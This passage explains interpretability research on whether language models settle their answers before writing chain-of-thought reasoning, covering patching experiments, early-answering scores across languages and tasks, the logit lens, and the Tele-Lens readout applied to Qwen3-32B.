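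To test whether the early value of B mattered, Kudo and colleagues replaced the vectors at the end of its equation with ones from a problem where B had a different value. The final answer always changed to match. But when they made the model continue from the original written steps, the answer always matched those steps instead. The early result therefore seems to influence the answer by shaping what the model writes. However, the replaced vectors included the one at the changed number itself, so they could have carried that number as well as the sum, and the experiment doesn't show which the model used.

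Interrupting a model is another way to find out how early it can answer. Liu, Zhao and colleagues cut off the written reasoning at different points and made the model answer at once. They also checked whether the correct answer had already appeared in the text, and combined the two measurements in a score:

score = average over all cut-off points of a × (1 − g)

Here a is the model's accuracy at a cut-off point, and g is the share of its correct answers that were already in the text. If the model is right 60% of the time at one cut-off point, and a quarter of those correct answers were already in the text, that point contributes 0.45.

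With no written reasoning, accuracy on grade-school problems in English was already around 20%. The 32-billion-parameter model's score was 0.53 on these problems in English, 0.30 in Swahili, and only 0.06 on AIME competition problems in English. The model often formed its answer to an easy problem before writing it, but almost never did so on hard problems.

The score reflects written reasoning as well as hidden reasoning. By the halfway point, a model may have written most of the intermediate results, with only one short step left to do internally. A correct answer at that point shows that the model could finish the problem without more text, but not that it had solved the whole problem before writing. Accuracy with no written reasoning is better evidence of hidden reasoning, provided the model hasn't memorised the problem.

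The researchers also used the logit lens to track the rank of the correct answer through the layers. The curves had much the same shape in every language, even though accuracy when answering early differed greatly.

In *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how far ahead a model's hidden vectors predict its answer. They trained a small network, Tele-Lens, to predict the final answer from the vector at each token of the written reasoning. They applied it to 12 kinds of task in two models, one of them Qwen3-32B.

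One task was to decide whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list. As Qwen worked through the list, the readout gave the correct answer a probability of about 50%, no better than chance, until the model had processed the last digit. The probability then jumped to 94%. Without written reasoning, Qwen's answers were also close to chance, so on this task both the readout and the behaviour indicate that it had no answer in advance.

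On common-sense and general-knowledge questions, the readout often detected some sign of the answer within the first few tokens. Xu and colleagues call this a vague gist rather than the result of a plan. On almost every task, the early readout was less accurate than the same model's answers when it had to respond without reasoning. Either the readout missed part of what the model had computed, or the model had not yet tried to settle on an answer because it was about to write out its reasoning. A weak early signal therefore doesn't show that a model needs the written reasoning to reach its answer.
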